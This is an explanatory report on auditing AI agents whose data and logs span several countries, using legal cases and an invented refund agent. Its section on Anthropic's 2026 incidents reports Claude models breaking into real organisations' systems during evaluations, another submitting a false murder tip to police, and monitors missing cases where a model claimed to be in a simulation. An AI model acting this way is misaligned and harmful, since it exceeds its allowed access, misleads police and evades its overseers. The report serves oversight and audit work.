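Ireland's case against TikTok, the largest recent test of remote access, concerned European users' data that staff in China could open remotely. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened its investigation in September 2021 and announced its decision on 2 May 2025. TikTok had failed to show that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. According to PPC Land, the €530 million in fines consisted of €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not properly telling users about them. The DPC also gave TikTok six months to bring its processing into line with the GDPR or suspend the transfers.

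TikTok's appeal automatically suspended the duty to pay but not the order to stop the transfers, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, so TikTok asked the High Court to pause that order too. In the Irish High Court's *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that compliance would cost billions of euros, most of which it couldn't recover even if it won. The DPC replied that the transfers put the rights of 159 million monthly users at risk.

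The High Court sided with TikTok on 13 November 2025. It found the risk to users limited and temporary, and the potential damage to TikTok nearly impossible to quantify. Digital Policy Alert records that the Supreme Court dismissed the DPC's appeal on 30 April 2026. According to RTÉ, the Supreme Court expected only a short wait for a ruling on the main case, because the High Court had already heard it. A year after the DPC's decision, TikTok had not yet had to pay the fine or stop the transfers.

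These rulings on the pause didn't decide whether the transfers were lawful, so companies shouldn't read them as permission for remote access, especially if they can't show losses in the billions. The DPC's reasoning would also apply to the hypothetical support contractor in India, whose access needs equivalent protection. The retailer should have a written assessment of that protection before the contractor gets a password.

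It is less certain how a regulator would treat an agent's own choice of a foreign tool. TikTok's case concerned employees, Italy's order against DeepSeek concerned a chatbot, and India's central bank has acted against card networks over where they stored payment data. The ICO's enquiries about agents in October 2026 brought no penalties. But the retailer would struggle to blame the agent for the Singapore transfer, because a person put the translation service on the approved list.

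## Auditing when the records are in another country

If the retailer in our example keeps German customers' data in Frankfurt, it has to keep their part of the agent's log there too, because the log repeats the names, amounts and messages from each refund and falls under the same rules. A German auditor can easily open a log in Frankfurt, but an auditor in India or the United States will find it harder. Under one set of rules from India's central bank, the bank's own supervisors have access to payment records, while foreign regulators must ask for permission.

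### India's rule for payment data

The Reserve Bank of India's directive *Storage of Payment System Data* (April 2018) observed that some payment companies didn't store their data in India. The bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to data held by these companies and their suppliers. It gave the companies six months to store all payment data only in India, although they could also keep data on the foreign leg of a transaction abroad. They also had to submit a board-approved report from an auditor listed by CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency.

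The Reserve Bank of India's later FAQ, also titled *Storage of Payment System Data*, lists the data that the directive covers. The list includes customers' names, account details, transaction references, times and amounts, all of which an agent's log could contain. The retailer is not a payment company, so the directive probably doesn't cover its own log. But if its Indian payment partner used an agent for domestic refunds, much of that agent's log would have to stay in India.

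Payment companies may process payments abroad, but they must delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. A model host that kept the partner's domestic payment records for 30 days would probably put the partner in breach. Foreign regulators may receive payment data only with the Reserve Bank's approval.

The Reserve Bank of India began to penalise card networks in 2021, more than two years after its deadline. From 1 May, it barred American Express and Diners Club from adding domestic customers (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI takes supervisory action on Card Networks*, 2021). It did the same to Mastercard from 22 July (Reserve Bank of India, 2021). Existing customers could keep using their cards.

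Diners Club complied first, and the Reserve Bank of India lifted its ban in November 2021, after six months (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI lifts the business restrictions imposed on Diners Club International Ltd*, 2021). Mastercard's ban lasted nearly 11 months, until the Reserve Bank found its compliance satisfactory in June 2022 (Reserve Bank of India, 2022). The ban on American Express lasted nearly 16 months, until August 2022 (Reserve Bank of India, 2022).

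The bans made the networks store their data in India, but none of these notices reports that supervisors had been refused a record or had found a problem by reading one. The stated aim also doesn't explain why the data must be stored "only" in India, since a full copy there, with a right to inspect it, would give the Reserve Bank the same access. Forbidding other copies mainly makes the data harder for foreign authorities to reach and for a company to audit from its head office.

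### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad. To judge an audit, its inspectors read the work papers, in which the auditor records the checks behind its opinion. For more than a decade, China restricted the inspectors' access to work papers held there.

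The law firm Clifford Chance (2022) traces the dispute to a 2009 rule from China's securities regulator. Work papers containing state secrets could not leave the country without its approval, and foreign regulators needed approval to inspect Chinese audit firms. In 2010 the PCAOB asked to inspect the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks, and the authorities refused. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the affiliates, who later settled, with failing to produce documents. The firms risked punishment in the US if they withheld the papers and in China if they handed them over.

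Congress then put pressure on the companies that the firms audited. According to Akin Gump's *Navigating the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, the act became law on 18 December 2020. If the PCAOB lacked complete access for three years in a row, the SEC would ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. Congress later cut the period to two years. The PCAOB (2021) counted 191 companies, worth about $1.9 trillion, whose auditors it couldn't fully inspect.

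China and the PCAOB signed an agreement in August 2022. The PCAOB (2022) set three conditions for complete access:

- It alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Its staff see complete work papers, with nothing blacked out, and can keep what they need.
- They can question everyone involved in the audit.

The PCAOB tested the agreement before relying on it. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they deliberately chose some audits of the kind China had previously withheld. They also asked for two batches of documents by set dates and received both on time. In December the PCAOB concluded it had complete access.

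Caixin Global's *US audit watchdog finds deficiencies in first China inspection* (2023) reports that inspectors found significant shortcomings in three of four audits by PwC in Hong Kong and all four by KPMG Huazhen, on the mainland. The sample was small and chosen partly for risk, so it can't show how common bad audits were. The PCAOB noted that first inspections elsewhere had produced similar results. Its *All International Updates* records $7.9 million in fines against three China-based firms and four people in November 2023.

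Access has continued, but American officials are not fully satisfied. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a September 2025 speech, the PCAOB's acting chair George Botic counted about 70 new US listings by mainland Chinese companies that year. Most had hired auditors based outside China, which Botic promised to examine closely. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reports that the SEC's chair told senators in February that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai. It was the first visit to mainland China by a PCAOB head, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

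### What carries over to agent logs

The PCAOB's three conditions would work well in the retailer's contract with its US model host. The retailer's auditor should be able to pick any case without warning, see and keep the full record, and question the engineers who changed the model. The retailer should also test this access before a dispute, for example by asking for the records of 20 cases of its choice within five working days.

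Other parts of the Chinese case don't apply to the retailer. The US could threaten to shut companies out of its stock market, whereas the retailer can only threaten to switch providers, which may not worry a large model host. Inspectors in Hong Kong could work from thousands of pages, but the retailer's agents produce 300,000 records a day. An agent also can't testify reliably, so the auditor has to question the people who set it up.

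Delay is also more harmful in audits of AI agents. The PCAOB waited 12 years for complete access after its 2010 request. If a model host deletes transcripts after 30 days, even a two-month argument over access can leave the auditor without the evidence.

### Laws that block disclosure

The law firm Skadden (2021), writing about the PCAOB's difficulties abroad, lists data protection laws, state secrecy laws and "gatekeeper" laws, which let an auditor hand over papers only through a local regulator. All three could affect an agent's log, though state secrecy laws are unlikely to apply to records of kettle refunds.

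Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data has no force without an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. But the article leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfers intact. If a US court ordered the retailer to produce its German log, the retailer could not justify the transfer by citing the order alone. The Article 49 exception for legal claims might still allow it to send the records needed to defend itself.

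China's rules are stricter. Under Article 41 of its Personal Information Protection Law, a company needs official approval before it gives foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies personal information stored in China. Article 36 of the Data Security Law applies the same requirement to data of any kind. If the retailer entered China and kept a log in Shanghai, it might satisfy Article 41 by removing everything that could identify a customer, but it would still need approval under Article 36 to give those bodies the log.

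None of these three articles is aimed at an auditor the retailer hires, but that auditor must still follow the ordinary transfer rules. A company also can't safely get around the Chinese articles by having a private auditor pass the records to a foreign regulator.

### One incident, three logs

Suppose the retailer's model still runs in the US. It makes 9,000 refunds to Indian customers on 20 January, according to its own log in Frankfurt, but its Indian payment partner's records show 9,120 payments. At €40 each, the extra 120 cost €4,800. Each log in this invented incident contains part of the explanation:

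| Log | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer, Germany | 150 payment requests timed out, and the agent sent each one again; model listed as 7.1 | Whether any of the timed-out payments went through |
| Payment partner, India | Two valid payments for each of 120 orders | Why the agent asked twice |
| Model host, US | Model 7.2 replaced 7.1 just after midnight UTC | Whether any money moved |

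So that the auditor can match these records, the retailer has to attach its own number to every model request and payment request, log which model request led to which payment, and require both suppliers to store the numbers. The partner's payment reference isn't enough, because a request that timed out never returned one. All three should also record times in the same time zone. Midnight in India comes five and a half hours before midnight UTC, so totals for "20 January" would otherwise differ even if every payment were correct.

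The matched logs show that model 7.2 immediately repeated requests that had timed out, although 120 of the original payments had gone through. The day before, 150 requests had also timed out, but model 7.1 checked each payment's status before trying again and caused no duplicates. The change of model is therefore the likely cause of the duplicates. If the contract required notice of the change, the retailer can claim the money from the host. The host can fairly reply that the retailer should have had its payment service block second refunds for the same order.

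### Four ways to combine the evidence

The retailer could copy all three logs to one place. An auditor could then follow any case from start to finish and look for patterns that nobody expected. Frankfurt is the best place because the German records are already there. The Reserve Bank's rules let companies store a copy of the Indian part of a cross-border payment abroad, which probably covers these refunds. The rules wouldn't allow this for refunds between two Indian accounts. Combining the logs also means that a thief, or a court with power over the retailer, could get all the records at once.

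Alternatively, the auditor can send queries to the places where the logs are stored and receive only the results. For the duplicate refunds, it could work like this:

1. The Indian partner searches for orders with two payments and returns 120 order numbers.
2. The retailer looks up those orders in Frankfurt and returns the numbers of the model requests that led to the repeated payments.
3. The US host looks up those requests and returns the model version that handled each one.

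With these queries, the auditor can find the new model without sending a customer's name or message across a border. The auditor can then compare it with model 7.1 by running the same queries on the previous day's time-outs. The order numbers may still be personal data, so sending them abroad needs a legal basis. The auditor also depends on each company to search its whole log, which the retailer can test by making a few dummy refunds and checking whether the search finds them. Queries are less useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

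A third design has each company export a daily fingerprint of its log, along with a redacted row for every action that gives the request number, time, outcome and software version. Auditors can later use the fingerprint to prove that a record hasn't changed, but they need the redacted rows to find a duplicate payment, which they can probably do by the next morning. The rows leave out the messages, so they can't settle a dispute over whether the agent promised a customer a second refund. Redaction also doesn't remove every legal restriction, since India's rule covers times and amounts as well as names.

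Local auditors can read the full records without moving them and send only their conclusions. They are the best choice when the wording of a message matters and the message can't leave the country. But an auditor in India who saw only the partner's log would find 240 valid payments and no explanation for them. The lead auditor also has to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence, as American investors did with Chinese audits before 2022.

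| Design | Questions it can answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Copy everything | What happened, in what order and why, including unexpected patterns | Some records can't legally leave |
| Send queries | How many cases broke a known rule; which version handled them | Patterns that nobody thought to search for |
| Export fingerprints and redacted rows | Whether totals match; what order events came in; whether a record has changed | What the customer and the agent wrote |
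| Use local auditors | What a message meant; whether a local record is convincing | Causes that lie in another country's log |

The retailer should probably export redacted rows every night and send queries when the totals don't match. It can request full records for only the disputed cases, which are easier to justify transferring than a whole log. The 120 cases here, with 15 actions each, come to 1,800 records, or less than 4 MB. Local auditors can examine any records that have to stay in the country. The suppliers' contracts need to cover all of this before the agent starts work, including an order to stop deleting records as soon as someone reports a mismatch.

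## Finding the harmful action among millions of records

The duplicate refunds in January were discovered because two totals disagreed. Most bad refunds would not cause such a mismatch. If the invented retailer's agent refunds a customer who wasn't eligible, its log still matches the payment service's records, and someone has to find that case among the day's 20,000.

A database query can find a harmful action when the rule it breaks is exact. It can check every refund above €200 for an earlier approval, or list every customer whose refunds exceed €500 in a month, which would catch the five claims of €190. Such queries cost almost nothing to run and cover every case. But a person or an AI model has to read the case to find an invented promise in a reply.

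### What a random sample can show

Reading all 20,000 cases at two minutes each takes about 667 hours a day, while reading a random sample of 300 takes ten hours.

If the reviewers find nothing wrong in any of the 300 cases, the auditor can still calculate an upper limit on p, the share of all cases that are bad. The chance that 300 random cases are all good is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a p of about 1%, so a clean sample is compatible with as many as 200 bad refunds a day.

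A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean cases, gives nearly the same answer. To show that fewer than 1 case in 10,000 is bad, the reviewers would need about 30,000 clean cases. That is more than the agent handles in a day, and reading them would take 1,000 hours.

Sampling is good at detecting common faults but poor at detecting rare ones. If a mistaken instruction spoils 1% of cases, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 case in 10,000 is bad, a system that handles 20,000 cases a day produces two bad ones daily. Reviewers who read 300 cases a day will see one about every 33 days and miss about 65 others in that time.

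The reviewers can find bad cases more often by sampling more heavily from the refunds they expect to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 refunds a day fall between €150 and €200, and one of the day's two bad cases is usually among them. If half the sample comes from this group, the reviewers will find a bad case roughly once a week instead of once a month. But this depends on guessing the right group, and the retailer has to reweight the results before estimating the error rate for all refunds.

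### What a screen adds

A screen is a program, often an AI model, that reads every case and flags the suspicious ones for a person. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. With 90% recall, a 1% false-alarm rate and two bad cases a day, the retailer can expect these daily averages:

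| | Bad cases | Good cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled by the agent | 2 | 19,998 | 20,000 |
| Flagged | 1.8 | 200 | About 202 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 19,798 | About 19,798 |

The screen correctly clears 99% of harmless actions, but fewer than one in 100 of its flags is correct. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so a 1% error rate produces about 100 false flags for every harmful action.

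The screen is still a large improvement over random sampling. Reading 202 flagged cases takes less than seven hours, less time than reading the random sample, and reviewers see nearly two bad cases a day instead of one a month. They may still miss them, though. Each bad case arrives among more than 100 good ones, and in Anthropic's test of human approval, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the retailer's reviewers did no better, they would recognise one bad refund every four days.

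A second screen could check only the flagged cases. With 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 12 cases a day, of which 1.6 would be bad, and a person could read them all in under half an hour. This assumes the two screens make unrelated mistakes. If both misclassify the same kind of refund, the second will mostly repeat the first's errors.

The retailer also has to estimate its screen's recall, because nobody knows how many bad cases the screen missed. It can plant 100 known bad cases among the records. If the screen flags 90 of them, its recall is probably between 82% and 95%. That estimate applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

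Measuring the false-alarm rate requires an even larger test. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but by the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 600 false alarms a day at the retailer.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic faced a much larger version of this problem in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic checked whether its own models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can hack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations'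 systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of those runs. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Even a 10% sample would have had slightly less than an even chance of including one of the six runs, and about a 0.3% chance of including all three incidents.

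The July search relied on an AI agent to look through the records. It was fast, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

On 9 September, Anthropic reported that it had later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to read. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

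Searching these records by hand would have been impractical. At two minutes each, the 9.2 million transcripts alone would take about 150 people a year to read, and two minutes is far too short for the runs that mattered, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The result is reassuring about other break-ins, but less conclusive than it appears. Finding all four known incidents is a small test of recall, since a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it set up the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar one. Claude could read only the transcripts that the first scan selected, so a harmful action that left no sign of internet access would have remained unread among the other 472 million.

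The gap in July is a useful warning for the retailer because nobody gave the missing transcripts to a reviewer. Even a screen with 90% recall catches none of the cases that never reach it, so the retailer should compare the number of cases screened each day with the number opened.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, five days before Anthropic's review began, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

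Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

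Both Anthropic and the police had a record of the tip all that time. Anthropic's transcript would have shown what the model did, but the police record looked like ordinary spam. As the two hacked organisations also found, an organisation that receives an agent's output often can't tell that anything is wrong, so the company running the agent has to do most of the searching.

Checking the run against its instructions would not have been enough. Bot Mutiny recounts that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. If the retailer had no rule about couriers' damage-claim forms, the refund agent could cause similar trouble by filling one in with details the customer never gave, and a reviewer who checked only for broken rules would clear the case.

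The results of a search also depend on how severe an incident must be to count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases in that report, including sensitive forms submitted on real websites, had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. That comparison is fair, but a search for incidents as severe as the break-ins could correctly exclude the transcript of a false murder tip, which the police would still want to know about. The retailer should therefore list the harms it screens for and include some that matter mainly to outsiders, such as a false accusation of fraud.

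| Event | When it happened | When it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August | About seven months |
| Earliest of the other break-ins | April 2026 | Anthropic found it on 24 July | About three months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | 81 days |

All three delays are longer than the 30 days for which the invented retailer keeps most full transcripts. The January incident came out after about seven months, so a company that kept its logs for only the six months set by the EU's AI Act might already have deleted them. The retailer should screen each transcript within a few days of the case closing and keep every one it flags, because otherwise it may delete the evidence of a harmful action before learning about it.

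Nian and colleagues call the time between a violation and its discovery "audit detection latency". They use it to measure how good an audit is but don't make it a condition of auditability, so a system with long delays can still count as auditable. This fits their definition, but speed deserves more weight when an agent repeats its mistakes. An unnoticed €5 overpayment to every customer would cost the retailer €8.1 million in 81 days, however well the log recorded each payment.

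### When AI reads the logs of AI

Cost is the main argument for AI review. Suppose a refund transcript is 15,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments by which model hosts usually charge) and the host charges €1 per million tokens. Having an AI read all 20,000 cases then costs €300 a day, and paying people €20 an hour to read the flagged cases adds about €135. Having people read every case would cost more than €13,000 a day.

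Even the cheaper option may not pay for itself through the refunds it catches. If a bad refund costs the retailer €190, catching 1.8 a day saves at most €342, less than the €435 the review costs. The screen is worth the money if one bad case helps the retailer find a mistaken instruction that affects thousands of cases, or if the mistakes include leaks of personal data.

Missed cases are harder to price. Anthropic tested two of its automated reviewers on three of the incidents. One was a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, built on Claude Opus 4.8. The other was the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it happens. The share of actions they flagged varied greatly:

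| Model in the incident | Monitor reading afterwards | Classifier checking beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50%, during the attack | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1% | 66% |
| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident | 7% |

Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

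Seeing an agent's reasoning can also help a reviewer detect harm, as it did in the research model's incident. The monitor reacted to the model's own remarks about the harm it had caused, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed the incident without them. The tool calls alone gave it too little evidence. The sensible course is to run the review twice, with and without the reasoning, and to follow up a flag from either. For the retailer, this would raise the AI cost to about €600 a day and could nearly double the number of false alarms.

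Anthropic's stricter classifiers, which are meant to detect hacking misuse, would have caught all three incidents, since they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript. But Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much of the legitimate work there.

Critics of AI review also worry that a model will share the blind spots of the model it reviews. Anthropic's evidence suggests that shared context can matter as much as shared training. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the reasoning or other context that preceded them. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run.

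The retailer can use this by giving its reviewer the order, the policy and the tool results, and asking whether the refund was correct before revealing the agent's conclusion. It could also use a reviewer model from another developer, which might avoid errors that come from the agent's training, but one more company would then receive every customer's message.

Human reviewers can weaken the process at its last stage by dismissing valid flags. Anthropic's automated monitors had flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, but the company found that reviewers had dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. By spring 2026 Anthropic was also producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The retailer should at least record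 who dismissed each flag and why, then have a colleague recheck 20 dismissals a day, which takes 40 minutes.

The retailer should use AI review because it is the only affordable way to read every refund. But people should also read a small random sample, drawn partly from cases the AI cleared. This sample will almost never catch a rare mistake, but it can reveal a common one that the AI doesn't recognise as a mistake and that reviewing only flagged cases would miss.

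### Finding the step that went wrong

Once the auditor has found a bad refund, someone has to work out which agent caused it and at which step. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark for this task built from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the earliest mistake in each run whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

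Those models are now obsolete, and current ones would probably do better. The gap between the two figures is still informative, because an auditor who knows which agent was responsible must still find the one step that matters among many. CatchBench (2026), which Nian and colleagues cite, compares how detectable failures are from evidence gathered before, during and after a run.

People also find this difficult, even with complete transcripts and plenty of time. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. Six weeks later, it attributed the same behaviour partly to the models, which had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude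 believed based only on what Claude had written. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about how to read the evidence, and they never found a single cause in the models' training.

Rerunning a case from partway through helped correct the earlier account. In July, Anthropic had noted with cautious optimism that the research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model many times from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns, which showed that the original transcript, though accurate, had recorded an unusual outcome.

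Anthropic also put other models in the same position. At key points in the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined to take the next step about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 always declined, which suggests that the model was a cause. But Opus 5 almost never declined on the research model's transcript, so switching models would not have reliably fixed the problem.

The retailer could apply the method to a wrong refund. Suppose the fraud agent fetched another customer's refund history and reported no sign of fraud, so the refund agent paid. The auditor restarts the case 20 times from the lookup, with the correct history and a dummy payment tool. If the refund agent makes no payment in 18 of the reruns, the lookup was probably the decisive mistake. The test doesn't rule out other effective corrections, since a rule in the payment service that compared customer numbers would also have stopped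 the payment.

Mistakes that cross from one case to another are harder to trace. Nian and colleagues point out that when one agent serves several users through shared memory, it can apply something from one user's work to another's, even without an attacker. If the refund agent saved a note that "this customer may return items after 60 days" and later used it for someone else, the second customer's transcript would show a generous refund with no obvious reason. The auditor can find the source only if the log records which notes the agent read and which case produced each one.

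### Working out who wrote what without a log

Sometimes the log is missing or covers only part of the work. An agent's text may end up in an email or a report without any record of which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues tested a partial remedy called implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signature in the text itself:

1. Each agent has a secret key. As its model writes, the key slightly shifts the odds among the possible next words.
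2. A reader sees nothing unusual, but over a long enough passage the choices form a pattern that matches the key.
3. An auditor who holds the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for points where the best match changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped the true ones by 81% to 84%, and it recovered the order of the agents' contributions even more accurately. In a harder test that removed everything identifying the agents, its score for naming the agent fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. That is far too low to blame anyone, although other methods scored at most 4.2%.

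The model has to add the signature as it writes the text, so the retailer would need its US model host to build this in and would have to keep the keys safe. The method recovers the order of passages in the final text, which may differ from how the agents passed work to each other. It can't check whether an action complied with a policy or repair an altered record.

The signature would help little with refunds. It covers text, not payments, and a translation service rewrites the reply before it reaches the customer in Germany, which would probably destroy the refund agent's pattern. Short messages also offer few word choices in which to hide a pattern. The false police tip was three sentences long, and to check it for a signature, the police would have needed the key and a reason to suspect that a machine had written it.

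## Testing whether a deployment can be audited

A company can test whether a deployment can be audited by asking an outsider to reconstruct some past cases from its responsibility matrix, signed log and map of data flows, much as companies test backups by restoring a few files. Otherwise, it may discover only during a dispute that these records are not enough to answer an auditor's questions.

### The reconstruction test

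The outsider should choose the cases from a list that the deployer doesn't control. If an auditor of the invented retailer picks refunds from the retailer's own log, they can't pick a refund that was never logged. The payment service's records are a better list, but they leave out refunds the agent refused, so the auditor should add some customer complaints.

Half the cases should be random and half should come from groups in which mistakes are costly, such as refunds above €200. They should also cover the whole period for which the retailer keeps records, including cases whose full transcripts it has already deleted. For each case, the auditor works only from records:

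1. Name the person who was accountable for the decision on that day.
2. List every action in order, including blocked attempts and hand-offs.
3. Decide whether the agent followed each company rule, or note that the records can't settle it.
4. List every country that the customer's data reached.
5. Check the records against a fingerprint that someone outside the company has held since that day.
6. Write down how long each step took.

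If the auditor has to call an engineer, the step fails, because in a real dispute the engineer may have left or may be the person at fault. The fingerprint must also date from the day the log was recorded because, as Nian and colleagues point out, signing an old log doesn't prove that nobody changed it before it was signed.

Timing the steps shows where the records are hard to use. Suppose each case takes an hour, half of it spent looking up countries in suppliers' lists of subprocessors. At 40 cases a week, one person would need three weeks for the 120 duplicate refunds in January. An up-to-date list of suppliers' countries would halve that time.

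Past cases can't reveal everything missing from the log, because some actions, such as database lookups, leave no trace at the payment service. The auditor can plant refund requests from fictitious customers, keep a private list of what the agent did with them, and restart the agent's software during some of them. Mandato plans similar tests of its gateway. In a hypothetical test of 100 planted cases, the log contains all 90 ordinary ones but only six of the ten in which the auditor restarted the software halfway through a payment.

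It also helps to give a few cases to a second auditor who hasn't seen the first one's answers. If the two name different owners for the same refund, the records are ambiguous, even if both felt sure.

### Scoring the refund agent

Nian and colleagues provide measures for scoring such a test. Suppose the auditor of the refund agent randomly selects 20 small refunds and 20 above €200. A small refund takes 15 actions. A large one takes 17, because the payment service first blocks it and a clerk then approves it. The 40 cases contain 640 actions in total.

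The invented log lacks six of the 20 approvals, and the fraud agent uses a shared login, so the auditor can't tell from the log which manager authorised the agent's three actions in each case. The auditor needs ten fields for each action and checks five rules for each case: eligibility, fraud check, approval, original payment method and "EU only" data.

| Measure | All 40 cases | The 20 large refunds |
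|---|---|---|
| Share of actions in the log | 634 of 640 (99%) | 334 of 340 (98%) |
| Share of necessary fields, for actions in the log | 6,220 of 6,340 (98%) | 3,280 of 3,340 (98%) |
| Share of rule checks the auditor can decide | 194 of 200 (97%) | 94 of 100 (94%) |
| Share of actions with a full delegation chain | 514 of 640 (80%) | 274 of 340 (81%) |
| Approval rule alone: share of cases the auditor can decide | 34 of 40 (85%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

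Under Nian and colleagues' definition, a run is auditable only if every measure reaches a threshold that suits the deployment, but they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. If the retailer chooses 95% for each of the first four measures across all 40 cases, it fails only on delegation chains. It can fix that by giving the fraud agent its own login. Every score would then be at least 97%, which is enough to pass, but an auditor still couldn't tell from the log whether six of the 20 large refunds had approval.

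The problem would be even harder to see in a score for the whole log. If 30% of the 400 large refunds a day lack an approval record, the log is missing 120 of about 300,000 actions and is still more than 99.9% complete. (The sample included only 20 large refunds, so the true share lacking a record could be from about 12% to 54%.) The retailer should set a separate threshold for each important rule and require 100% for approvals.

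If the payment service's records contain the six approvals, the retailer has only a logging fault. If they don't, the payment service may have paid without approval, which is much worse.

The measures also don't show whether an entry is true. If a log wrongly listed Ireland as the region for the Singapore translation, it would still get full marks for that field and for the "EU only" rule, so the auditor can't just count filled fields.

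The retailer would still need an audit trail if it spent the money on blocking bad payments because, as Nian and colleagues argue, a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. The invented result supports their argument, since the payment service correctly blocked all 20 large refunds at first, but the retailer still can't tell from its log who released six of them.

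### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues also propose the Auditability Card, a six-question disclosure form modelled on the "model cards" that describe an AI model's uses and limits. They fill it in for Aegis, their gateway for tool calls. The last column gives answers for the invented refund agent.

| Question | Aegis | Invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and policy decision | The same, plus approvals |
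| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls; no delegation chains | Blocked attempts, approvals and hand-offs |
| Which policies can a program check? | Rules that the user configures | Five refund rules, but not promises in replies |
| How much of the responsibility chain is available? | Immediate caller and session; only part of the chain behind them | Full chain for the refund agent, shared login for the fraud agent |
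| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | The same, plus outside timestamps |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery; depends on outside evidence | Payment service's records cover payments, but nothing covers lookups |

The card is most useful before a company buys something. The retailer could ask each supplier to fill one in, and the answer to the last question would show whether the retailer needs a second source of evidence. Nian and colleagues want agent frameworks to generate part of the card automatically from their settings, which would save work and make overly optimistic answers less likely. The card has no question about the countries where suppliers process data, so the retailer should add one.

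A card describes how a system is supposed to work, and so does a written policy. The refund agent's card correctly lists approvals among the things the agent is set up to record, yet the test found six missing. The invented retailer has a rule that clerks approve large refunds, a row for it in the matrix and a field for it in the log, but would still have failed a test of whether it can prove that clerks approved them.

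### How real systems fare

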